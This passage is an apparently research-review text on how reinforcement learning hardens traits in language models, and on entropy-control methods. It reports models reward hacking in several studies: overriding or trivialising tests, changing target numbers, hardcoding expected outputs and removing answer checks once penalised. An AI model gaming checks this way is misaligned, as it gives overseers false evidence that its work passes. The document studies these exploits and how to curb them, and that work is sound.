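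They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and, following common practice, kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, passed only because o4-mini had cheated, which nobody had asked it to do. The researchers first trained eight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters by reinforcement learning alone, and only two learned to cheat. They then fine-tuned the other six on o4-mini's solutions before training them with GRPO on 4,000 new problems.

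After fine-tuning, these models still almost never cheated at the start of reinforcement learning, but several began cheating within 100 steps. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the exploit rate reached 80% to 90% during training and more than 96% in the final evaluation.

The highest cheating rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 96.3%, overstates its trait rate as defined here because the model always chose the most probable next token, which hides less likely alternatives. When it sampled normally, it cheated in 85.0% of cases. If the model began at the 1.2% found in the examples, reaching 85.0% raised its log-odds by about 6.1, more than the 4.4 needed to go from 55% to 99%.

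A cheating rate of 1.2% is enough for training to reinforce the exploit, because about 9% of groups of eight responses would contain at least one case. If a cheating response were the only one in its group to pass, its advantage would be +2.65. Overriding the test also works on every problem, so no prompt penalises it. Li and colleagues suggest that this could explain why the exploit grew so much, though nobody has measured the couplings in these models.

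To confirm that the bad examples were responsible, Khalifa and colleagues repeated the training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without those examples. The model then almost never cheated, and it solved about 78% of the problems, more than with any other remedy they tried.

The examples may also have determined how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated. In nearly all its exploits, it changed the test, a method found in o4-mini's solutions. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target number. The two models differ in size as well as training, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

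### Dose, resistance and transfer

Some models resisted. Llama3.1-8B almost never cheated even after fine-tuning on the bad examples, and Llama3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. To find out whether some had simply seen too few examples of cheating, the researchers prepared sets of 2,000 solutions in which 5%, 10% or 20% were exploits. They used these sets to fine-tune three smaller models before reinforcement learning:

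| Model | Final exploit rate with 5% bad examples | Final exploit rate with 10% or 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | about 80% | about 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | about 40% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | about 19% | 45–52% |

In every model, cheating began later with a 5% share than with higher shares. In Llama-3.2-3B, the share affected only how quickly cheating developed, as we would expect if the gap in reward between cheating and solving the problems stayed constant. In the two Qwen models, it also affected the final rate of cheating, possibly because these models learned to solve more of the problems before the exploit took over, which would have narrowed the gap.

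The share of bad examples seems to matter more than their number. Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20% after seeing fewer than 200 exploits among 15,599 examples, but reached about 80% after seeing 100 among 2,000. The larger set also contained many more honest solutions, which may have protected the model by teaching it to solve the problems. *Backdoors in RLVR*, however, reports that when the reinforcement learning data itself was deliberately poisoned, about 200 poisoned prompts were enough, whatever the size of the dataset.

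The habit also spread to different tasks. Khalifa and colleagues tested the models on HumanEval, a set of Python problems, and showed them some of the tests. Another model judged which of the solutions that passed the visible tests were exploits. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of these solutions judged to be exploits rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-8B, it was still 3% after fine-tuning and rose to 17% only after reinforcement learning. The models often cheated by writing the expected answers directly into their programs, so the habit that spread was broader than changing the test. The exact figures are uncertain because the judge agreed only moderately to substantially with human reviewers.

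Such a tilt doesn't always spread. In another experiment, the researchers told the model during training that it could override the test. It did so almost every time, but the cheating nearly disappeared when they removed the instruction after training. This may be because the instruction made cheating common from the start. Most groups would then soon have contained only cheating answers, leaving little training signal to spread the behaviour to other prompts.

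### Why the starting rate doesn't settle when a habit takes over

All else equal, an exploit that is initially more common should take over sooner. If the reward gap is constant, an exploit that starts at 0.1% of responses takes about 50% longer to reach half of them under the natural gradient than one that starts at 1%, and about nine times as long under the plain gradient. But other differences between training runs can outweigh the starting rate.

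*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) compared 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems, using models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. In some runs, the models could exploit the reward by writing a weak test for their own program, and in others by writing code that handled only the examples in the question. The paper defined onset as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled responses were exploits. Some models that produced exploits more often before training reached onset later than models that produced them less often.

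Onset also varied among runs that started from the same model. It came earlier when the trainer sampled more responses per problem, which makes a rare exploit more likely to appear and be rewarded. It came relatively early when training began with easy problems. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems concentrated near the end, where few honest solutions compete with the exploit. Onset varied even between repeated runs with identical settings.

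These results don't contradict *Countdown-Code*, which varied the share of bad examples while keeping the rest of the training the same. Deng and colleagues cite earlier work in which the initial rate helped predict onset. The initial rate is informative but not enough to predict when a particular run will go wrong.

They therefore built a simulator that tracks the probabilities of a correct solution, an exploit and any other response for each problem. It learns from a few real runs how rewarding a response to one problem changes the probabilities on all the others. Using ten runs of the small model, it predicted the median onset for eight training set-ups of the larger model with an average error of 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of each set-up. Both errors were zero for one set-up, probably because its runs never reached onset. Without that set-up, the simulator's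 average error is 12.9%.

Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to help prevent exploits, choosing four new orders for the same set of problems. In real training, exploit onset came 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orders. Only the order changed, so the same starting model and problems can lead to very different amounts of cheating by a given step.

A shortcut that is rare at the start can spread more than a common one. Among solutions that passed only the examples in the question, ordinary faulty programs were common at first and programs with hardcoded outputs were much rarer, but the hardcoded programs eventually took over. In the simulator, the problems that most influenced others were those where the model had produced this kind of shortcut. Estimating each problem's influence may therefore be a better way to find where a habit will spread from than counting how often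 the habit appears.

### The goblins in OpenAI's models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a habit of using goblins and gremlins in metaphors spread in widely used models. After the release of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's responses, and "gremlin" 52% more often. The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced it to an optional personality called Nerdy, whose instructions asked for playful language.

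The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. The average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response without that personality. The personality's instructions explained part of the difference. But in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward for the Nerdy style also scored responses with creature words higher than responses to the same tasks without them.

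This reward was for style and didn't come from a verifier. OpenAI reported no measurements of entropy, so the case can't show that entropy collapse caused the habit. The habit also never became near-certain. Even if every Nerdy response had mentioned a goblin once, the other responses would have averaged about one mention per 78 responses. The case is evidence that a small preference can spread, but not that it becomes something the model does almost always.

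OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy instructions, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without them. For a rare trait, equal proportional rises mean roughly equal rises in log-odds, as a coupling near 1 would produce. For example, a tenfold increase could take one rate from 0.1% to 1% and another from 0.001% to 0.01%. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training. The parallel rise fits that explanation, but another part of training could also have raised both rates.

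The habit then reached later models through their training data. OpenAI reuses some model-written responses for supervised fine-tuning, and it found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. This creates a loop in which a rewarded habit appears in more responses, some of those responses become training examples, and the next model shows the habit more often from the start. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

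OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training when the company found the cause, so for that model it added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress mentions of goblins.

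## Why a near-certain trait is hard to train away

Removing the reward that favours a trait, as OpenAI did with its goblins, stops the trait's growth but doesn't reverse it. To make the trait rarer, a developer has to train against it, usually by penalising responses that show it. GRPO can act on a penalty only by comparing responses with the trait to responses without it, and a model that almost always shows the trait produces few responses without it.

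### How often a group contains an exception

Suppose a developer subtracts 0.1 from the reward of every response that restates the question. If all eight responses in a group do so, the penalty lowers every reward equally and has no effect on the update. At a trait rate of $p$, the chance that a group of eight contains at least one exception is $1-p^8$:

| Trait rate | Groups of eight with an exception | Average push against the trait |
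|---|---|---|
| 55% | 99.2% | 0.46 |
| 99% | 7.7% | 0.026 |
| 99.9% | 0.8% | 0.0026 |

The last column assumes all eight responses are correct. The size of the penalty then cancels out, as the size of a bonus does, so raising the penalty doesn't help in these groups. The average push is about 18 times weaker at 99% than at 55%, and about 175 times weaker at 99.9%.

Without the division, the plain gradient would take about 70 units of training to bring the trait down to 10% from 55%, 607 from 99% and 5,130 from 99.9%. The natural gradient would take only 24, 68 and 91 from the same starting points, because it gives rare responses more weight. But a trainer can't give extra weight to a response that the model never produces.

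A developer may not notice that the correction has stalled, because loss and accuracy can look stable while groups with equal rewards contribute nothing (*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, 2026). Such groups are common even without a penalty. In a GRPO run on maths problems, *EP-GRPO* (2026) found them in 54% of training steps early on and 62% later. These groups affect training only through the KL penalty, if there is one.

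The exceptions also have to earn more reward on average than the penalised responses. If responses that restate the question are correct 95% of the time and the exceptions only 80%, a penalty of 0.1 still leaves restating ahead by 0.05, so training continues to strengthen it. The gap in accuracy could arise if the model got better at solving problems in its usual way and had little practice at any other.

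The problem extends beyond GRPO. In *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved that a prompt's expected gradient approaches zero as the standard deviation of its rewards does, even if the average reward is far from the best possible. They give reversing an existing behaviour as an example of where this matters. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam don't solve the problem, because they rescale the gradient of the whole batch, which prompts with varied rewards still dominate. The researchers thought at the time that language models would rarely be near-deterministic, but this is normal for a hardened trait.

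### A penalty can promote the next habit

Even when a penalty works, the model may switch to the alternative that was already most likely rather than the best one. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three options, whose rewards *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) lists as 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. The policy starts with probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. It soon shifts from the worst option to the second-best, because the second-best starts out five times as likely as the best. It then takes more than 7,000 iterations to move away from the second-best. If the 1% and 5% are swapped, the policy is close to the best option after 100 iterations.

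Mei and Osband propose a gradient that gives less weight to options with negative advantages, especially rare ones, and it escapes much faster in this example. The new gradient wouldn't help much with a yes-or-no trait. The slow escape in the example comes partly from a third, worse option, which makes the second-best option look good by comparison. When there are only two options and one is nearly certain, the new gradient moves the log-odds at almost the same rate as the plain gradient.

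*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a substitution of this kind in language models. In one task, a small model answered simple questions and earned an extra 0.1 reward for each use of "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite" on questions about colour. The researchers penalised all of these words except "indeed", and the model learned to write "indeed" consistently. They also trained Qwen3-8B on the Countdown-Code task with a penalty for replacing the test with a trivial one. The model stopped doing that, but in about 26% of responses it removed the test's check on which numbers its answer used.

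### Early and late corrections compared

The most direct comparison of early and late correction is in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (Xu, 2026). Xu trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer multiple-choice questions about videos, then shuffled the frames and measured the share of answers that stayed the same. A high share suggests that the model ignores the order of events. Under ordinary training, the share rose from about 0.76 to 0.91, mostly between steps 16 and 24.

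Xu then applied the same penalty for 50 steps, starting from three points in that run. The share ended at 0.60 when the penalty began before the rise, and at 0.74 to 0.78 when it began during it. When the penalty began after the rise, the share stayed between 0.78 and 0.88. Xu concludes that there is a critical window for intervention.

The evidence for such a window is weak, because the late correction also started from a higher level. The early correction lowered the share's log-odds by about 0.8 and the late one by between 0.3 and 1.0, so the late penalty may have been just as strong. In another run, the habit still formed when the same penalty was applied from the first step. Its share rose to 0.89 before falling to 0.67, which suggests that a late correction might also have succeeded with more time. The experiment also doesn't test the near-certain case, because at a rate of 91%, over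 half of all groups of eight would still contain an exception if every prompt had the same rate.

Other experiments show that penalties can work while a model still shows a habit only some of the time. Khalifa and colleagues penalised tampering with the files in Countdown-Code during reinforcement learning, and the share of exploits on the separate HumanEval problems fell from 38% to 15%. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) uses a method that adds a penalty whenever it detects a new habit during training. Some habits became much rarer, but others persisted. The rewards came from a model of human preferences, so the result may not carry over to training with a verifier.

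### Why a higher temperature helps only in part

A trainer can make exceptions more common by raising the sampling temperature, the constant that divides every logit. A temperature of 2 halves the log-odds of a choice between two tokens, so a trait at 99% appears in about 91% of samples and one at 99.9% in about 97%. The share of groups with an exception rises from 7.7% to 53% for the 99% trait and from 0.8% to 22% for the 99.9% trait.

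But temperature acts on every token, including those where the alternatives are mistakes. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, measured the cost in a model trained by RLVR on Countdown, the number puzzle on which Countdown-Code is based. They used a program to list all the valid solutions to each puzzle, then calculated coverage, the share of these solutions that appeared in 320 samples:

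| Temperature | Accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 27.7% | 13.8% |
| 1.0 | 26.7% | 14.9% |
| 1.3 | 22.2% | 16.9% |
| 1.6 | 10.7% | 18.4% |
| 2.0 | 0.9% | 14.7% |

At a temperature of 2, discarding tokens with less than 5% of the top token's probability raised accuracy to 23.8% and coverage to 19.4%. That was the highest coverage in the sweep, but it was still below the 33.7% from earlier in training. The same filter could remove the exceptions a developer needs. If it is applied after temperature scaling, an alternative that started at 1% survives at a temperature of 2, but one that started at 0.1% doesn't.

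A higher temperature also means the responses no longer come from the policy being trained. If the trainer corrects for this by giving the extra exceptions less weight, the updates become less noisy but their average stays the same, leaving aside GRPO's division. Razin and colleagues found that a higher temperature, a higher learning rate and an entropy bonus were all inadequate fixes for vanishing gradients. Undirected randomness, such as training on random rewards without clipping, which raised entropy in Chen and colleagues' experiments, would make useful choices less fixed along with the trait.

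Larger groups avoid these problems but take more compute. To have a 50% chance of including at least one response without the trait, a group needs 69 responses if the trait appears 99% of the time, and 693 if it appears 99.9% of the time.

### Are the alternatives erased, or no longer started?

A model that never shows an alternative may have lost the ability to produce it, or may just no longer begin it. Zhou and Li distinguished between these possibilities by grouping Countdown solutions by their first number and operation. For example, some solutions that make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9 begin with "4 ×" and others with "5 −".

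The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO and also studied public checkpoints of a similar model trained with GRPO. In the PPO run, accuracy rose from 5.1% at step 50 to 28.5% at step 275, while coverage fell by 67%, from 33.7% to 11.1%. In the GRPO run, coverage fell by 43%. Coverage also fell by about half on 58 problems that the PPO model solved at both steps, so the loss wasn't limited to problems the model could no longer solve.

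Most of the change was in the openings. The researchers took valid solutions written by their program and compared the model's probabilities for them at steps 25 and 275. Tokens in the opening had become about 90 times less likely on average, and later tokens only about 1.3 times less likely.

They then wrote the opening for the model, for example "Let me try: 4 *", and let it continue. The late PPO model produced a valid solution of the chosen kind in 1.8% of attempts without this help and 21.2% with it. The early model, given the same openings, succeeded in 11.3%. In the GRPO run, the late model's rate rose from 10.4% to 18.8%. Some increase was inevitable because the researchers had made the first choice for the model, and picking the remaining steps at random would have succeeded about 7% of the time. But the improvement over the early model shows that training hadn't destroyed the ability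 to complete these solutions.

The result was clearest for 28 openings that the model had used at least 5% of the time at step 50 but never in 320 samples at step 275. When the researchers supplied these openings, the step-275 model succeeded in 52.9% of attempts and the step-50 model in 47.5%. In a broader set of 276 unused openings, the success rate was 8.7%. Some alternatives therefore remain easy to recover, while others were probably never strong or have become much weaker.

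Sampling more wouldn't have found the missing openings efficiently. Of the 337 that didn't appear in 512 samples, 336 didn't appear in the next 512 either. If a penalty depends on groups of eight samples, those groups would almost never contain one of these openings.

### Three ways to bring alternatives back

For a trait such as restating the question, these results suggest that the model could still solve problems well if it started differently. A developer could write the first words of each response so that the model goes straight to the working. Kim and No, in *Where Rollouts Begin*, report that the first token of the reasoning is usually highly predictable but unrelated to correctness, and they vary it to make training samples more diverse. However, training only on the continuation wouldn't directly teach the model to choose the new opening, so the update has to include the opening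 tokens.

Supervised fine-tuning can train on responses without the trait even if the model rarely produces them. The gradient on the log-odds for such a response is $-p$, where $p$ is the trait rate, so one example pushes the log-odds down by 0.55 at a trait rate of 55% and by 0.99 at 99%. This push grows as the trait becomes more certain, while the average push from a penalty shrinks. A few examples may be enough. Razin and colleagues found that, on some datasets, fine-tuning on 1% of the inputs before reinforcement learning achieved 96% of the reward from fine-tuning on all of them.

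Zhou and Li also fine-tuned a model on several solutions per puzzle. With four solutions each, it reached 70.9% coverage and 33.3% accuracy, compared with 26.8% coverage and 42.9% accuracy for the late GRPO model. Because they started from the original model, this shows that supervised training can teach variety, but not that it can restore variety after a collapse. The variety also might not last, because when they trained the fine-tuned model with GRPO for 500 steps, its entropy averaged only 0.085 nats over the last 100.

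An earlier checkpoint is another source of alternatives. Zhou and Li set the weights in layers 20 to 28 of the late PPO model halfway between their values at steps 50 and 275. On 100 test problems, coverage rose from 11.1% to 15.2%, and accuracy didn't fall. Asking the model to use a different method raised coverage only to 12.5%.

If a trait's log-odds changed in proportion to the parameters, averaging the parameters of a model that shows the trait 55% of the time with those of one that shows it 99% of the time would give a rate of about 92%. The trait would still be strong, but half of all groups of eight responses would contain at least one without it, so a penalty could start to work. The 55% model would have to be a checkpoint from before the trait became fixed, so developers need to keep early checkpoints.

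A different search method might also help. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that makes small random changes to a model's parameters, scores the changed copies and moves towards the better ones. Models trained with this method, alone or after GRPO, solved more problems within 32 attempts than models trained with GRPO alone. The changed copies may differ in how often they show a trait, but the researchers didn't track traits.

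Zhou and Li also tested alternative correct solutions rather than unwanted habits, and each of those solutions starts with a few known tokens. A model that guesses from surface clues may need a different method, which a few opening tokens can't supply. Their results also suggest a risk for any correction: if training can make a solution disappear from samples while the model can still complete it, a penalised habit might likewise persist and return when a prompt or an opening triggers it.

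### Deleting a habit instead of retraining it

Ward and colleagues removed a habit after reinforcement learning without needing to sample responses that lacked it. Before training, they added two sets of parameters to Qwen3-8B. When a monitor detected a trivial test in a Countdown-Code response, the update changed only the first set. Other responses updated both. They also trained the model on separate coding problems with the first set switched off, so that the model would work without that set.

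By the end of training, the full model replaced the test in up to 38% of responses. Deleting the first set of parameters reduced exploits of every kind to nearly zero, and the model still solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before reinforcement learning. This reduction depended on restricting which responses updated each set. When every response updated both sets, deleting the same parameters left exploits in about 22% of responses.

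A rate of 38% is far from certain, and no experiment described here trained away a trait that RLVR had fixed near 100%. Deletion shouldn't depend on how often exceptions occur, so it might also work on such a trait. But the developer must add the parameters and build a monitor before training starts, which is difficult for a trait that nobody expects.

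## Methods that slow the loss of entropy, and what they do to a trait

It would be easier to stop a trait from becoming near-certain than to train it away afterwards. Developers already have several methods for slowing the loss of entropy, and these might also slow a trait's rise to near-certainty. The studies described below measured entropy and accuracy, but none tracked how often an unwanted trait appeared, so the effects on traits are inferences from the update rules.

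### Entropy bonuses and KL penalties

An entropy bonus adds policy entropy, multiplied by a coefficient $\alpha$, to the objective. Of the four coefficients Cui and colleagues tried, 0.0001 and 0.001 did little, 0.005 held entropy steady but didn't improve accuracy, and 0.01 made entropy explode. A KL penalty also kept entropy stable in their tests, but it lowered accuracy.

For a trait that depends on a single choice between two tokens, we can work out where each method would eventually lead. Let $d$ be the average advantage of responses with the trait minus that of responses without it. In an evenly split group, GRPO's scaling makes $d$ twice the reward gap. With an entropy bonus, the part of the objective that concerns the trait is $p\,d + \alpha H(p)$, which is highest when

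$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{d}{\alpha}$$

The KL-penalised optimum has the same form, except that $d/\beta$ is added to the reference model's log-odds. With both coefficients at 0.005, the final trait rates are:

| Starting trait rate | Difference in advantage $d$ | With an entropy bonus | With a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 55% | 0 | 50% | 55% |
| 5% | 0.01 | 88% | 28% |
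| 55% | 0.01 | 88% | 90% |
| 55% | 0.05 | 99.995% | 99.996% |

The entropy bonus pushes a trait towards the same rate wherever it starts. It would weaken a 55% preference that earns no extra reward, but it would also raise a rare bad habit from 5% to 50%. That rate isn't always 50%. If ten opening words lead to restating the question and only one leads straight to the working, equal probabilities for all eleven would make the model restate the question 91% of the time.

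An entropy bonus and a KL penalty both keep the odds of a rewarded trait finite, but neither removes the reward gap, and a gap of 0.05 is enough to make the trait nearly certain. If the trainer adds a reward bonus for the trait, GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards amplifies that bonus enough to overwhelm both methods in groups where every answer is correct.

The entropy bonus and the KL penalty offer more protection when the trait merely accompanies correct answers, because the gap in reward between responses with and without the trait closes as the model improves. The bonus then pulls the trait back towards an even split, and the penalty pulls it back towards the reference model's mix. The trainer can calculate the bonus from the model's probabilities at each position, so its pull doesn't depend on sampling a response that lacks the trait. But when 99% of responses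 have the trait, a bonus coefficient of 0.005 pulls only as hard as a 0.023 difference in advantage, so recovery would be slow.

A fixed coefficient for the entropy bonus is difficult to choose, so Jin and colleagues used an adaptive one. It rises by a small step whenever entropy is below a target and falls otherwise, and the bonus is applied only when entropy is below the target. With the starting entropy as the target, maths accuracy was slightly higher than with ordinary GRPO, but with a target of 0.2 nats it was lower, at 43.1%. Because the target applies to average entropy, varied wording can keep entropy at the target while a trait becomes fixed.

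A KL penalty also constrains the policy less if developers periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that $k$ stages with a coefficient of $\beta$ should have the same optimum as one stage with $\beta/k$. With $d$ and $\beta$ both at 0.01, each stage adds 1 to a trait's log-odds, so a trait that starts at 55% rises to 77%, 90%, 96%, 98.5% and 99.5% over five stages. Developers may still have good reason to reset the reference, because in the paper's experiments with a learned reward model, resets led to a significantly higher true reward than a single stage.

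### A higher upper clip

Raising clipping's upper limit, usually from 20% to 28%, lets an update reinforce rare tokens further. A token sampled at a probability of 2% can then rise to 2.56% before its own term stops pushing, instead of 2.4%. Jin and colleagues varied both limits while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths, with four updates per batch:

| Lower and upper limits | Final entropy (nats) | Maths accuracy | Coding accuracy |
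|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 20% | 0.018 | 45.0% | 12.4% |
| 20% and 28% | 0.539 | 44.0% | 5.9% |
| 28% and 20% | 0.016 | 43.9% | 11.4% |
| 12% and 20% | 0.047 | 42.2% | 8.6% |
| No clipping | 0.067 | 45.0% | 9.4% |

The higher upper limit prevented the collapse but didn't improve maths accuracy, and it left coding accuracy at less than half that of ordinary GRPO. During training, coding accuracy tended to be lower when entropy was higher (rank correlation −0.89). High entropy may have interfered with a skill that the maths training didn't practise. Removing clipping raised entropy much less, probably because it also removed the lower limit, which protects rare tokens from suppression. In experiments averaged over three runs, Park and colleagues also found that both limits affect entropy when the rewards are real.

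*Learning on the Job* (Hübotter, Diaz-Bone and colleagues, 2025) reports more favourable results from training Qwen3-8B on competitive programming problems. With an upper limit of 20%, entropy fell steadily and test accuracy stayed poor. With 28%, entropy rose and accuracy improved greatly, and 32% did better still. Lowering the limit to 20% late in training, to use up the extra entropy, helped slightly in maths but not in general. Cui and colleagues, by contrast, found that a limit of 28% helped early on, but training later became unstable and accuracy declined.

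If an alternative to the trait is rare but earns as much reward, the higher limit lets its probability rise more in each batch. At a probability of 10%, its log-odds can rise by 0.28 in one batch instead of 0.20. This should reduce any bias that clipping creates towards the more common of two equally rewarded options. The higher limit doesn't help if the alternative earns less, because updates then mostly lower its probability.

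The higher clipping limit can make a trait become fixed sooner if the trait is rare and rewarded. If clipping strictly capped how much an exploit's probability could grow in each batch, and the exploit reached that cap every time, its probability would rise from 1% to 50% in 16 batches with the higher limit and 22 with the usual one. A harmless habit that accompanies a rare but successful method would spread faster for the same reason.

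Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *STARE* that the higher clipping limit makes little difference with only one update per batch, because clipping is then largely inactive.

### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Cui and colleagues designed two methods that act only on tokens with high covariance scores. A token's score is the product of how far its log-probability and its advantage lie from their batch averages. Clip-Cov randomly removes some of the tokens with scores between 1 and 5 from the update, up to 0.02% of all tokens in the batch. KL-Cov penalises changes to the highest-scoring tokens, which were the top 0.2% in their 7-billion-parameter model and the top 0.02% in the 32-billion-parameter one.

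Both methods kept entropy well above that of ordinary GRPO. When GRPO's entropy levelled off, KL-Cov's was more than ten times higher. Accuracy also improved, but two later comparisons found smaller gains or none. The table shows average maths accuracy. The higher-clip column uses an upper clipping limit of 28%. The benchmarks differ between studies, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Study and model | GRPO | Higher upper clip | Clip-Cov | KL-Cov |
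|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 38.8% | 40.4% | 40.6% |
| Cui and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B | 45.8% | 47.2% | 50.3% | 52.2% |
| Jin and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 45.0% | 43.5% |
| Hao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 44.2% | 44.7% | 45.7% | 44.4% |

None of these studies independently replicates the large gain at 32 billion parameters. On Qwen2.5-14B, Hao and colleagues found that Clip-Cov scored 41.2%, below GRPO's 42.9%. Cui and colleagues themselves saw no relationship between the level at which they held entropy and the model's accuracy.

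Clip-Cov can also fail outright. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* describes a Clip-Cov run in which a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. Its responses ran on to the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. Nearly every response then failed, so most updates had no reward signal and no tokens for Clip-Cov to remove.

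Whether these methods protect a trait's alternatives depends on which tokens they select. Suppose policy entropy is 0.3 nats, so the average log-probability is −0.3. In groups of eight with right-or-wrong rewards, a token in a correct response can then score at most 0.3 × 2.65 ≈ 0.80, which is too low for Clip-Cov to select it. Clip-Cov therefore never limits the reinforcement of a trait in correct responses, and can only keep tokens in wrong responses from being suppressed.

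In an evenly split group, a token in a wrong response has an advantage of −1 and scores above 1 only if its probability is below about 27%. When a trait is at 55%, its alternative is at 45% and scores 0.5, so Clip-Cov does not protect it. At 1%, the alternative scores 4.3 and qualifies, but Clip-Cov selects at random from the qualifying tokens. Based on the scores Cui and colleagues measured at the first training step, roughly 1% to 2% of tokens would qualify, so each would have only a one or two in a hundred chance of being spared. KL-Cov, with the setting for the smaller model, would select the alternative at 1% because its score is well inside the top 0.2%.

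KL-Cov's penalty measures distance from the policy that sampled the current batch, not from the original model. It can slow the loss of an alternative within a batch, but the next batch starts from the updated policy, so a steady reward gap can still make the trait nearly certain.

Clip-Cov has a further weakness when the reward includes a bonus for the trait. If seven of eight correct responses show the trait, the one without it has an advantage of −2.65. At a probability of 1%, its token scores 11.4, which is above Clip-Cov's upper bound of 5, so the method does nothing to limit the token's suppression. KL-Cov has no upper bound and would penalise the change.

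Both methods should help somewhat more when a trait accompanies correct answers, because its alternative then appears more often in wrong responses. When both options earn the same reward, the methods should favour the rarer one, whether that is a useful alternative or an undesirable habit. This applies only to traits that depend on a few identifiable tokens. A habit of guessing from surface clues may be spread over a whole response, with no single token scoring highly enough for either method to act on it.

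### Positive-advantage reweighting

Because training only on correct responses made entropy collapse, Jin and colleagues reduced those responses' influence. They multiplied the loss of every token with a positive advantage by a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. One version began at zero and raised the weight during the second half of training, and another raised it after each pass over the data. A third adjusted it by 0.05 at each step to keep entropy near 0.2 nats:

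| Method | Final entropy (nats) | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% |
| Weight raised in the second half | 0.330 | 44.9% |
| Weight raised after each pass | 0.052 | 45.1% |
| Weight adjusted to hold entropy | 0.187 | 45.7% |

The third version had slightly higher maths accuracy than any other method in the study, but its coding accuracy was 6.9%, compared with 12.4% for GRPO.

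The effect on a trait may be much smaller than the effect on entropy. Consider one prompt with a large group of responses, of which a share $a$ are correct. In ordinary GRPO, the advantages of correct and wrong responses differ by $1/\sigma$. Reweighting reduces this difference to

$$\frac{a+\lambda(1-a)}{\sigma}$$

Adding the same amount to every advantage doesn't change the average update, so only this difference matters. The average update therefore keeps its direction but becomes smaller. At an accuracy of 50% and a weight of zero, it is half its usual size, so the trait takes twice as long to become fixed and accuracy twice as long to improve. When the model reaches a given accuracy on that prompt, the trait has changed as much as it would have under ordinary GRPO.

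This holds whether a trait has a reward gap, has none, or correlates with correctness. If the trait earns a bonus and every response is correct, the same formula applies with the trait rate in place of $a$. At a trait rate of 99%, setting the weight to zero would still leave 99% of the push.

The large differences in entropy that Jin and colleagues measured must come from things this average leaves out, such as small groups, repeated updates on each batch, clipping and the optimiser. For example, when every response in a small group shows the trait, reweighting gives the responses a negative total advantage, which makes the trait slightly less likely, whereas ordinary GRPO wouldn't change it. Reweighting might therefore protect alternatives better than the formula suggests, but it would take an experiment to show whether the effect is large enough to matter.

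### STEER and other token weights

STEER, from Hao and colleagues, estimates how much each token's update will change entropy at its position. It then gives the token a weight of

$$w = 0.7^{\,|\Omega|/\Omega_{\max}}$$

where $\Omega$ is the estimated change and $\Omega_{\max}$ is the largest absolute change in the batch. The token with the largest effect keeps 70% of its weight, while tokens with little effect keep nearly all of it. The rule restrains increases in entropy as well as decreases, which the researchers say makes training more stable.

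Averaged over six maths benchmarks and two training runs, STEER scored 48.6%, compared with 44.2% for GRPO and 45.7% for Clip-Cov. On three coding tests at three model sizes, it beat GRPO by 0.5 to 2.5 points. In another experiment, the researchers loosened the clipping limits so far that clipping almost never applied. Under these limits, an entropy bonus made entropy rise rapidly and Clip-Cov didn't control entropy reliably, whereas with STEER entropy fell at first and then settled. STEER reached 48.5% accuracy, compared with 46.0% for the entropy bonus.

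STEER's minimum weight means it can cut the push from the token that decides a trait by at most 30%, so a constant push would take at most 1.43 times as long to harden the trait. For a difference in advantage of 0.1 under the natural gradient, the rise from 55% to 99% would take no more than 63 units of training instead of 44. The delay would probably be shorter, because a choice near 55% has little effect on entropy and keeps almost its full weight. STEER doesn't reverse any token's push, so it can't stop the rise. With no reward gap, it has no built-in tendency to restore an even split.

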